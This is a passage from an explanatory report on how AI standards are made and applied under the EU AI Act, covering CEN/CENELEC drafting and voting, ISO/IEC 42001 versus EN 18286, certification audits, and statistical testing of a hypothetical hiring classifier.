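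ETSI, the third European standards organisation, began in telecommunications. The Commission addressed its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, but told them to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, notably on cybersecurity and on testing high-risk systems. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also publishes AI standards, and individuals can join many of its working groups without going through a national body. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are governments. All three have liaison status with SC 42, so their experts can contribute to its drafts. NIST has no vote in ISO, where ANSI represents the United States. It influences AI largely through its own frameworks.

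### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard goes through extra steps because it will have legal effect, starting with a request from the European Commission. The Commission sent its first request for AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act was law. In June 2025, after consulting the standards organisations and a committee of EU governments, it replaced that request with one that matched the final text of the Act.

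CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and can refuse a request. They had accepted the 2023 request and started work on it when the Commission replaced it. They had to give the Commission access to their project plan and report every three months, including on whether small firms and civil society could take part effectively. They also had to recruit experts on fundamental rights and data protection, whom a typical committee of engineers may not include.

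JTC 21 planned to cover the request's ten areas with five main standards, on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Further standards on datasets, bias and computer vision would supplement them. This avoids some repetition, but the hiring company may need several documents to cover one legal duty, and those documents have to be consistent with one another.

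European Commission officials observe JTC 21's drafting work. In its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry that followed a complaint about secrecy, the Commission stated that it had registered seven officials as observers and counsellors, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and may not write the text. The Commission considers the standards organisations responsible for the technical content and itself responsible for legal oversight. This division is hard to maintain in practice, because a working group will probably rewrite its robustness clause if an official says it is too weak to satisfy the Act.

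The Commission has a legal reason to oversee the drafting this closely. In the *James Elliott Construction* case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, partly because the Commission supervises how the standards organisations produce them.

When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public enquiry, during which anyone can comment and members vote. After JTC 21 has dealt with the comments, the final text goes to a second ballot, the Formal Vote, which CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* shortens to four weeks. In 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed that delayed draft standards for the AI Act could skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry vote was positive.

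The votes are weighted, so Germany's vote counts for more than Malta's. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN and CENELEC also count the votes twice, as CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* explains. They count the votes of all members, then only those of "Blue-type" members, those from the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. If the Blue-type members approve a standard, it passes even if the full membership is against it. If they reject a standard that the full membership supports, the technical committee discusses it and it goes to the organisations' technical boards. If the boards can't agree, their Blue-type members decide by another weighted vote.

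BSI can therefore help write an AI Act standard and vote on it, but British, Swiss and Turkish votes can't get it approved against the EU's votes. CEN and CENELEC adopted double counting to comply with a 2022 EU regulation, which makes sense because these standards can become part of EU law.

The standard also needs an Annex Z, a table matching its clauses to articles of the Act. Bisconti and Galisai argue that the match should be traceable clause by clause, because a vague table weakens the presumption of conformity and makes lawsuits more likely. The Commission then assesses the finished standard and decides whether to cite it. It did so for EN 18286 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert.

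An EU government or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard if it believes the standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If a standard fails the Commission's assessment before citation, the Commission can consider writing common specifications instead, though it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

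### The Commission's checklist

In many other fields, the Commission relies on outside consultants to assess harmonised standards. For the AI Act it decided to use its own staff, with help from its Joint Research Centre, but it kept the checklist that it had agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the consultants. The criteria that the Commission described to the Ombudsman include these:

- The requirements should be coherent with EU legislation.
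- The standard should not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably.
- The wording should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible and suitable for showing objectively that a product meets the legal requirements.
- Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, and not the competence or resources of a company.

The checklist works best for physical products. A standard for a pressure vessel can give a wall thickness and a test pressure, and two laboratories testing the same vessel will get nearly the same result. Several of the checklist's criteria are harder to apply to AI. A requirement to take "appropriate" steps against bias would probably fail the test of clear wording. But setting a fixed limit on differences in error rates comes close to interpreting what the Act means by adequate protection, and the checklist discourages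 interpreting the Act.

The last criterion fits EN 18286 particularly badly. A quality management standard consists largely of requirements on the company, because Article 17 of the Act imposes duties on the provider, not the product. The Commission cited EN 18286 anyway, so it presumably read the criterion loosely or considered it unsuited to this kind of standard. That seems sensible, but it means a buyer can't assume that a standard that passed the assessment literally meets every criterion on the list.

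### The February 2025 review

The Commission used the same checklist in February 2025, when it reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act at once. About a dozen officials from several departments and the Joint Research Centre commented on the drafts. They found problems with the drafts' structure and scope, how the standards related to one another, and how detailed the technical requirements were.

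The Commission's account to the Ombudsman gives no examples of these faults, so the ones here are hypothetical. If a logging standard only repeats that logs must capture relevant events, it tells the hiring company nothing beyond what is in Article 12. If the logging standard leaves the definition of those events to the risk management standard, and vice versa, the company could follow both and still not know what to record.

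The Commission considers the review useful because it showed the drafters what was missing while they could still fix it. It also gave the Commission's own staff practice in reviewing the texts. The review is fairly good evidence that the Commission was actually supervising the work, since it could have waited for the finished texts and rejected them. But the review also showed that the drafts still had basic faults nearly two years after the first request.

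### When Europe adopts an international text

JTC 21 can build on international work. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, and the similar Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC, allow the European bodies to adopt an international standard unchanged or to develop a text jointly, with one side leading the drafting and both sides voting on the same draft in parallel. For instance, Europe has adopted SC 42's terminology standard as EN ISO/IEC 22989, so a company that sells in Europe and Japan can use the same vocabulary in both places.

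In its request, the Commission prefers international terminology where it fits, but restricts the use of international standards as the basis for harmonised ones. The text of a harmonised standard has to be compatible with the purpose and approach of the AI Act, including its definitions and obligations, and with "Union values and principles". If the standard defines a term differently from the Act without contradicting it, the foreword and Annex Z have to state the difference, and the Act's definition prevails.

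The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 was not suitable as the standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. Adopting it would have been quicker than writing a new standard, since companies were already using it, but it differs fundamentally from the Act in how it defines risk and in the purpose of its management system. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, which can include the chance that a product sells badly. An organisation could therefore manage risk very well in the ISO sense without doing much to protect the people its software affects, such as job applicants it rejects.

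JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286 as a separate European standard. It follows the Act more closely, but countries outside CEN and CENELEC, including the United States, China and Japan, had no vote on it.

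## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 ask of an organisation?

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are both management system standards, so neither specifies how accurate or fair an AI system has to be. They share some text because the European committee adapted several clauses from the international standard. The main difference is that an organisation following ISO/IEC 42001 largely sets its own goals, while the goal of EN 18286 is compliance with the EU AI Act.

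### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, and any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can follow it. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same headings as those in other ISO management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already follows one of these standards can therefore extend its procedures to AI.

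Clause 4 is about context. The maker of the hiring software has to identify the laws, contracts and expectations that affect its AI, and the people with a stake in it, including job applicants. It has to state its role, since it may develop one AI system and use another. It then sets the scope of its management system, which could include the hiring software and leave out a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

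Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide the necessary resources, and give someone the authority to run the management system and report on how well it works.

Clause 6, on planning, contains much of what is specific to AI. The company must identify and assess AI risks using a method that gives consistent and comparable results, then decide what to do about each risk. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and set objectives, such as answering every complaint from an applicant within ten days.

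Clause 7, on support, covers competent staff, communication and the control of documents. Clause 8, on operation, requires the company to carry out its plans, repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes, and keep the results. Clause 9, on evaluation, requires the company to measure how well the management system works, audit itself, and have top management review the findings.

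Clause 10 is about improvement. Suppose recruiters report that the software ranks people with career breaks too low. The company has to correct the fault, look for its cause, and check whether similar faults exist elsewhere. If nobody had tested the software on applicants with career breaks, the company should change its test plan as well as the ranking. ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify how low a ranking is too low, so the company has to decide.

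### The 38 controls

According to the certification scheme Agent Certified, Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls (measures that reduce risk) in nine categories.

| Category | Controls | Example for the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools and people the software depends on |
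| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess the effects on applicants |
| Life cycle | 9 | Define how to test the software before release |
| Data | 5 | Record where the training data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell employers about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Make sure staff use AI systems as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agree who is responsible for what |

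Annex A is normative, but an organisation doesn't have to apply every control in it. The organisation works out which controls it needs to address its risks, then compares them with the annex to make sure it hasn't missed any it needs. It records the result in a statement of applicability, where it explains why it included or excluded each control. An organisation that sells AI but uses none itself, for example, could exclude the controls on use. Organisations can also add their own controls.

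The controls are short and leave many details open. For example, the control on event logs requires an organisation to keep logs while a system is in use, but lets it decide at which other stages of the system's life to keep them. A buyer who wants to know what a supplier does should therefore ask for the statement of applicability, and probably for some of the procedures behind it.

### Guidance on risk and impact

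Two other standards give advice on the assessments that clause 6 requires. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains how to assess an AI system's impact on people and society.

A risk assessment might show that the hiring company could lose its largest customer over a discrimination lawsuit. An impact assessment starts with the applicants, and might show that older people lose job offers because of the software and cannot find out why. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to consider the impact assessment in its risk assessment, so harm to applicants should count even if it never leads to a lawsuit.

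Both documents are guidance, and a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 using another method. But they do have some influence on audits. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) DOCUMENTATION REVIEW REPORT*, a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, requires the members of an audit team to know both documents between them. An auditor who has studied ISO/IEC 42005 will probably expect an impact assessment similar to the one it describes.

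### Getting and keeping a certificate

Independent certification bodies, rather than ISO or IEC, certify organisations. The NABCB checklist sets out the rules these bodies follow. It combines ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, with the additions for AI in ISO/IEC 42006.

Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client wants to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't audit the management system properly without that material, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. But the certifier may decide that it doesn't need to see the code.

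In stage 1, the auditors mainly review documents. They study the design of the management system, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the client does what its documents describe by interviewing staff, watching people work and examining records. For the hiring software, they might pick three recent updates and ask to see the risk assessment and test results for each. They can only examine a sample, and they must state this in their report.

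Auditors classify failures as major or minor. The certifier can't grant a certificate until it has verified that the client has corrected every major failure, but for a minor one it only needs to accept the client's plan to correct it. If it can't verify the corrections of major failures within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not be the ones who did the audit.

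A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, and the first must be within 12 months of the certification decision. These audits needn't cover the whole management system, but they always include complaints, internal audits and changes. In the third year, a renewal audit covers all the requirements again. The certifier can also visit at short notice after a complaint.

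Auditors visit once a year, but a company that updates its hiring model every month will release about 12 versions between visits, and the auditors may look closely at only a few of them.

### Rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certificates predate it. ISO (2025) says it supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 and should make audits of AI management systems consistent and credible.

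One of the strictest rules in ISO/IEC 42006 concerns conflicts of interest. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already bars certifiers from offering advice on management systems. According to NABCB, ISO/IEC 42006 also bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The certifier can't perform a client's internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses that contain only generic information, and it may point out possible improvements during an audit, as long as it does not recommend a specific solution.

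The ban exists because a certifier that had designed a client's procedure for detecting bias would later have to judge its own work. However, the client still chooses and pays its certifier.

According to the same checklist, auditors must have worked in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI for at least one. They also need at least 24 hours of training and some experience of auditing management systems. The team leader should have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, three information security audits will do instead, so someone who has mostly audited information security can lead an AI audit. This concession was probably unavoidable, since few people had audited AI management systems in 2025.

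ISO/IEC 42006 also limits how quickly a certifier can finish an audit. Its contents list includes a normative annex on audit time and an annex of worked examples (ISO/IEC, 2025). *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives audit-time figures that its publisher, the audit firm Sensiba, attributes to the standard. The figures depend on how many people work on AI and on the organisation's role.

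Suppose 40 people at the hiring company work on AI. The audit takes 6 auditor days if the company counts only as a developer or provider of AI, 8.5 if it counts as a producer, and 11.5 if it has several roles, which is almost six working days for two auditors. These totals must include report writing, but the certifier adds time if it has to evaluate corrections. The figures are only a starting point, because the audit time also depends on complexity.

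Audit time grows much more slowly than the workforce. For organisations with several roles, Sensiba gives 6.5 days for up to 10 people and 17.5 days for 126 to 175. Companies with the same headcount and roles start from the same figure in the table, whether they have one AI model or thirty. Auditors have little time to test a model themselves, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require them to.

### What a certificate shows

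An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an independent body examined a sample of evidence and concluded that the organisation's management system met the standard within a stated scope. The sample includes evidence that the organisation followed its own procedures. If a certified company's software fails, the company is more likely than most to have records that help explain why.

The certificate does not show that any particular system is accurate, fair or secure. The hiring company could document that its software is less accurate for older applicants, reduce the problem somewhat, and have its management formally accept the remaining risk. An auditor might object if this conflicted with the company's own policy, but the standard sets no limit on the difference in accuracy. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also notes that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

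ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability on which the certification is based, and to state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. The company may therefore advertise that it has a certified AI management system, but it may not put the certifier's mark on the hiring software or describe the software as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified".

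Well-known holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates include Amazon Web Services, which announced its certificate for a few named services in November 2024, and the AI developer Anthropic, which announced its own in January 2025. A reliable worldwide total is hard to give. Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, certifiers can choose whether to publish a list of their clients, so lists of all holders are likely to be incomplete. Certifiers must confirm the status and scope of a particular certificate to anyone who asks, so a buyer can easily check a single supplier.

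### What EN 18286 requires

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry in October 2025, shows how the European standard works. Members finished voting on the final version on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July and the Commission cited it in October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The wording changed somewhat between the draft and the final version. For instance, the final scope adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service.

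The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including at least those of the AI Act. This is narrower than the usual meaning in ISO 9001, which also includes what customers expect. Employers might like the hiring software because it is fast and cheap, but that would not count as quality under the draft.

A provider first identifies the legal requirements that apply to its system. For each essential requirement, it can choose to comply using a cited harmonised standard, common specifications, another standard or its own method. If it uses another standard or its own method, it has to justify the choice and provide objective evidence that it meets the requirement.

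The provider then turns the law into software requirements that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify. "The ranking shall be fair" would not qualify, because nobody could test it. The provider must also write test plans that include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. For example, the hiring company might decide that error rates for men and women may differ by no more than two percentage points. The requirement to set such measures is more concrete than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, although the company still chooses the number itself.

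After selling a system, the provider must monitor it until nobody uses it any more and review both planned and unplanned changes. It must report serious incidents to the authorities immediately, or at the latest within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died and 15 days in other cases.

Some of the draft's strongly worded passages are only recommendations. In an example about hiring software, the draft describes it as "essential to consult workers and workers' representatives" about possible impacts. But the example belongs to a clause under which the provider "should consider" consultation, so a company could conform to the draft without consulting any workers.

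### How it maps to Article 17

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system and lists 13 things that it must include. A table in the draft's Annex ZA matches each of them to clauses of the standard. In simplified form, the match looks like this:

| Article 17(1) | Subject | What the draft requires of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Compliance strategy | Plan how to meet each legal requirement and manage changes |
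| (b) | Design | Turn legal requirements into verifiable features |
| (c), (d) | Quality control and testing | Set test procedures and acceptance limits, and validate the system before release |
| (e) | Technical specifications | Choose standards or other methods, and document them |
| (f) | Data management | Control data from collection to deletion |
| (g) | Risk management | Manage risks throughout the system's life |
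| (h) | Monitoring after sale | Gather and review information from use |
| (i) | Serious incidents | Investigate and report them on time |
| (j) | Communication | Have procedures for dealing with authorities |
| (k) | Record-keeping | Keep documents up to date and available |
| (l) | Resources | Provide staff and tools, and check suppliers |
| (m) | Accountability | Assign responsibilities, including to top management |

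EN 18286 covers point (g), on risk management, only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9 of the Act. The draft suggests another European standard, prEN 18228, for this purpose but does not require it. EN 18286 therefore requires a provider to have a risk management system but leaves most of the details to other documents.

Annex ZA of EN 18286 marks Article 17(2) of the AI Act as "not covered". That paragraph lets a provider adapt its quality management system to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour and protection that the Act requires. The draft's introduction mentions the same idea, but a firm of eight people that uses shorter procedures than a multinational can't rely on the standard to show that they are adequate.

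The table also covers Article 11, which requires providers to draw up technical documentation, and Article 72, which requires them to monitor systems after sale. The presumption of conformity in Article 40(1) clearly applies to Article 11, because that article is in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter. The doubt about Article 40(1) described earlier applies to Articles 17 and 72, because Article 17 is in Section 3 and Article 72 is in a different chapter.

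The drafters seem to have either missed the problem or decided to ignore it. Their text defines essential requirements as those in Section 2, but nearly every row of the annex on "essential requirements" refers to Article 17. The European Commission's intention is fairly clear, since it told the European Ombudsman that its 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC covered Article 17. A court would probably give weight to that, but it might also reason that legislators who wanted to include Section 3 could easily have said so.

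### What conformity with EN 18286 shows

The AI Act doesn't require a certificate for EN 18286. The provider of the hiring software checks its own quality management system, and any presumption that the system complies with the Act comes from meeting the standard, not from being certified. A certificate could still help persuade a customer or an inspector.

Conformity with EN 18286 shows more about individual AI systems than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does, because the provider has to define requirements, run tests and keep technical documentation for each AI system that its quality management system covers. According to CEN-CENELEC, the management system's effectiveness depends partly on whether those AI systems meet the applicable requirements.

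It still doesn't prove that the hiring software is accurate or robust enough under the Act. The provider needs separate evidence of that, from other harmonised standards or its own tests. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's announcement that EN 18286 "changes everything" is therefore too strong, although the announcement describes the standard as one of the first building blocks in a larger set.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

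The Commission objected to using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 on two grounds, the standard's concept of risk and its aim. The standard does require organisations to consider harm to individuals and society, through the impact assessment, so the objection about risk is easy to overstate. But the organisation decides how to weigh that harm against threats to its own plans.

The draft of EN 18286 is more specific about harm. To judge the severity of a risk to fundamental rights, the provider considers factors such as how many people the harm affects, whether it can be undone and whether children are at risk. Lost revenue doesn't count as harm in this sense. A separate clause covers threats to the management system itself, such as a shortage of expert staff, with a note that these should not be confused with the risks of the AI system.

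The difference in aim seems the more serious obstacle. ISO/IEC 42001 does not oblige a company to make compliance with the AI Act its main objective or to include every high-risk system in the scope. If a company did both, its management system might come close to what Article 17 requires, but the Commission couldn't presume that everyone who follows the standard has done so. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* also says that the standard focuses on an organisation's practices, while the AI Act targets individual systems.

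| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Anyone who develops, provides or uses AI | Providers, mainly of high-risk systems |
| Main goal | Objectives that the organisation sets | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Risk | Effect of uncertainty | Probability and severity of harm |
| Room to leave things out | Controls, if the organisation gives reasons | Little, because the law sets the list |
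| Presumption of conformity under the AI Act | None | Intended for Article 17 |

### Moving from one standard to the other

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of its training, document control, assignment of roles and correction of failures to meet EN 18286. The clause in draft EN 18286 on what to record about failures is identical to the one in ISO/IEC 42001.

The company would still have to write a strategy for complying with the AI Act. The draft's comparison table lists no counterpart to this strategy in ISO/IEC 42001. The company would also need to reassess its risks in terms of harm to people, prepare technical documentation that an authority could examine for each system, and set up procedures for reporting incidents by the deadlines. It would have to add any high-risk system it had left out of its ISO/IEC 42001 scope, because Article 17 applies to that system either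 way.

A company that starts with EN 18286 and wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to compare its controls with the 38 in that standard's Annex A and write a statement of applicability. If it wants the certificate to cover AI that it only uses, such as a coding assistant, it has to extend its procedures to that AI. It also needs a programme of internal audits, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires but the draft of EN 18286 mentions only as information that a management review "should" include.

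The company may also have to add a way for staff to report concerns. ISO/IEC 42001 lists this as a control, and a company that leaves it out has to explain why. The draft EN 18286 copies the idea but says only that a provider "can" set up such a process, so a provider could have no reporting channel and would not have to give a reason.

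## How is a particular AI system tested against a standard?

EN 18286 requires the maker of the hiring software to set acceptance limits and test against them, but largely leaves the company to work out how. Separate standards, mostly from SC 42, define terms such as accuracy, describe how to run a fair test and list ways to check the data. They rarely set a pass mark, so a company that follows all of them may still have to decide whether its software is good enough.

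### The standards for testing

ISO's list of SC 42's projects shows where the main documents stood in June 2026.

| Document | Subject | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059:2023 | Quality model for AI systems | In force; enquiry vote on a second edition has closed |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 | Measuring classification performance | In force; a full standard to replace it has reached the enquiry stage |
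| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems | In force, but contains only information |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treating unwanted bias in classification and regression | In force |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | Parts 1 and 2 published; enquiry vote on part 3 has closed |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Data quality | All six parts published |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | Part 2 published; part 3 at the approval stage; parts 7 and 8 at an early stage |

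A quality model divides "quality" into named characteristics, so that a buyer and a supplier can specify and test each one separately. ISO/IEC 25059 adds characteristics for AI to the general model for software. The contents list of *AS ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024), Standards Australia's identical adoption, includes user controllability and functional adaptability. The standard also changes the definition of functional correctness because, according to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, machine learning systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". Payroll software that pays one employee the wrong amount has a bug, but a classifier that misjudges one applicant in ten may be working as well as anyone could expect. Testers therefore have to measure how often the classifier is wrong.

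The data quality series covers the data used to train and test a system. Part 2 defines measures of quality, and part 3 sets requirements for managing it. For the hiring software, a measure could be the share of past applications with no work history.

Part 2 of the robustness series covers formal methods, in which an engineer proves mathematically that a network has a certain property. For a given application, an engineer might prove that changing the length of a job by up to a month can never turn "recommend" into "reject". Part 3 will cover statistical methods, where the engineer tries thousands of altered applications and counts how often the answer changes. Sampling can miss a rare failure, whereas a proof covers every case in the stated range. But proofs become very hard for large networks, so most companies will probably rely on sampling.

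ISO's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), part 2 of the 42119 series, adapts existing software-testing standards to AI. In its risk-based approach, testers first identify what could go wrong and then choose tests to match. If the main danger is that the software ranks people with career breaks too low, the company should test it on many applications from such people, even if that leaves less time for checking how fast pages load. The final draft that ISO/IEC put to a vote in June 2025 has separate groups of tests for data and for models, and an annex with an example risk assessment.

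### Setting up a fair test

The most concrete of these documents is ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), which divides an assessment into five steps: choose the task, choose the metrics, run the evaluation, collect the outputs and calculate the results. The order matters because a company that chooses its metrics after seeing the outputs can pick the ones that make its system look good.

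Two of the document's firmest rules are that anyone comparing several models must test them all on the same data, and that the test data must not overlap with the training data. It also recommends that test data represent the intended use.

Overlap between training and test data can be hard to spot. ISO/IEC give the example of a model that learns to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers. If different recordings of the same person appear in both sets of data, the model can score well by recognising the voice. The hiring software could likewise score well by recognising people who applied twice.

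A related problem is a "channel effect", where a model learns how the data were collected instead of what they contain. If every photo of a cat is sharp and every photo of a dog is blurred, a model can tell them apart by sharpness. If an agency sent most of the good applications as PDFs, the hiring software might learn to score PDFs higher.

The tester also needs correct answers, known as ground truth, to compare with the outputs. For hiring software, these are usually recruiters' judgments, and recruiters disagree. The document suggests measuring their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. High agreement doesn't prove that the recruiters were right, though. If they all undervalued older applicants, software that copied them would score highly.

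### A worked example

Suppose the company tests its software on 1,000 past applications, and recruiters judged 200 of the applicants suitable. The software recommends 250 people for interview. Of these, 170 are suitable (true positives) and 80 are not (false positives). It misses 30 suitable people (false negatives) and correctly rejects 720 others (true negatives). TS 4213 defines these metrics:

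| Metric | Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (170 + 720) / 1,000 | 0.89 | Share of all applicants classified correctly |
| Precision | 170 / (170 + 80) | 0.68 | Share of recommended applicants who are suitable |
| Recall | 170 / (170 + 30) | 0.85 | Share of suitable applicants whom the software recommends |

Accuracy is the figure most likely to be advertised, but it is the least informative one here. Software that rejected all 1,000 applicants would have an accuracy of 0.80, because 800 of them are unsuitable. ISO/IEC warn that accuracy alone can mislead when one class is much larger than the other.

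Precision depends heavily on the share of applicants who are suitable. If only 5% were suitable and the software kept the same error rates, then out of every 1,000 applicants it would recommend about 43 of the 50 suitable people and 95 unsuitable ones. Precision would fall to about 0.31. A supplier's precision figure is therefore of little use to an employer with a different mix of applicants.

Software can easily raise its recall by recommending more people. Software that recommended everyone would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.20, so a requirement on recall alone would be almost useless.

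### Does it pass?

Suppose a standard for recruitment software requires a recall of at least 0.80, and a system achieves 0.85 in a test with only 200 suitable applicants. The system may still fall short of the standard, because a different 200 would have given a somewhat different figure.

A 95% confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. A common version for proportions is the Wilson interval. With a measured recall p of 0.85, a sample n of 200 and z = 1.96, the value that corresponds to 95% confidence:

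- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.843
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.049

The interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.89, so the data are compatible with a true recall slightly below the requirement. Whether the software passes depends on the decision rule:

| Decision rule | Value to compare with 0.80 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate must reach 0.80 | 0.850 | Pass |
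| The lower end of the two-sided 95% interval must reach 0.80 | 0.794 | Fail |
| A one-sided 95% lower bound must reach 0.80 | 0.804 | Pass |

The last two rules would both appear as "95% confidence" in a summary, but they give opposite results. A standard that requires a recall of 0.80 without specifying a decision rule is incomplete, because the company can choose whichever rule its system passes.

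None of these rules is right for every use. Under the first, software with a true recall of exactly 0.80 would pass about half the time, and software slightly below that would often pass too. Such software would pass the second rule much less often, but with a sample of only 200 suitable applicants, software with a true recall of 0.85 would fail it about six times in ten. The software tested needed to find 172 of the 200 to pass the second rule, two more than it found. A strict rule makes more sense where a missed case is dangerous. A company can improve its chances of passing by testing more cases.

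### A gap between two groups

The company also wants to know whether the software treats men and women alike. Suppose 100 of the suitable applicants are men and 100 are women, and the software finds 90 of the men and 80 of the women. Recall is 0.90 for men and 0.80 for women, a gap of ten percentage points.

The uncertainty in the gap combines the uncertainty in both figures. The standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.80 × 0.20/100) = 0.05, so an approximate 95% interval is 0.10 ± 0.098. The true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 20 points.

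TS 4213 lists several statistical tests for deciding whether a difference is due to more than chance. On these numbers, the chi-squared test without a correction for small samples gives a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, while Fisher's exact test gives 0.073, which is above it. Because the document lists both tests, a company could conclude from the same data that the difference is significant or that it isn't.

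The best estimate of the gap is ten points under either test, but the sample is too small to measure it precisely, so the second result is not evidence that the software is fair. To measure the gap to within about five points, the company would need about 385 suitable applicants in each group. If a fifth of applicants are suitable, that means almost 2,000 men and almost 2,000 women. The company may never have enough applicants from a small group, such as people with a particular disability.

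Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. If the company made ten independent comparisons and there were no real differences, it would still have about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. TS 4213 includes corrections for this, such as the Bonferroni correction, which would lower the limit for each of the ten tests from 0.05 to 0.005. That makes false alarms rarer but real gaps harder to detect.

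### Who sets the threshold?

The 0.80 requirement in the example is invented, and horizontal standards contain very few such numbers. An SC 42 specification on evaluating quality leaves out exact metrics and thresholds because they "vary depending on the nature of each system", according to the statement of purpose reproduced by AI Standards Hub.

Two users of the same hiring software could want different thresholds. A hospital that is short of nurses would rather interview a few unsuitable people than miss a good one, so it needs high recall. A small firm with one job and 2,000 applicants may care more about precision.

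Sectoral profiles are meant to supply the thresholds. In the clinical profile that Bisconti and Galisai propose, minimum sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity would apply to stated ranges of prevalence (how common the disease is among the patients). Stating these ranges deals with the problem of the changing mix of applicants in the example. The profile could also require the tool's confidence to be accurate for specified demographic groups. A recruitment profile would need to set limits on recall and precision, a maximum gap between groups and a minimum number of cases, and to state the decision rule.

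Few such profiles exist for AI. On ISO's June 2026 list, a specification on unwanted bias in healthcare AI was at an early stage, and for financial services SC 42 was only starting a report on which standards the industry needs. Some standards cover a particular type of system. Agarwal and Nene give the example of IEEE 3129, which sets out robustness tests for image recognition services. But image recognition has many uses, and a limit suitable for sorting holiday photos would be entirely wrong for finding tumours.

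When nobody knows a suitable threshold, Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards require a staged release, in which the provider starts with limited use, watches for harm and expands gradually. This is sensible for a new kind of system, although the first users bear more of the risk. In other cases the provider has to choose and defend its own limit, which gives it an incentive to choose one that its software already meets.

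### Repeating a test

Engineers normally expect a second laboratory that repeats a test to get the same result. Many AI systems, however, can give different outputs for the same input, even when nobody deliberately changes the settings. A laboratory can sometimes force identical outputs by fixing the random seed (the number that starts a sequence of random choices), the hardware and the software versions, but the system may then run under conditions that no customer uses.

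Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as "stability of measured properties under controlled variation". The laboratory would first take a baseline measurement with everything fixed. It would then vary conditions such as seeds, hardware or input noise in ways that resemble real use, and report how much the safety-relevant measurements change. The provider would declare which components behave randomly and supply a software environment for others to rerun the test.

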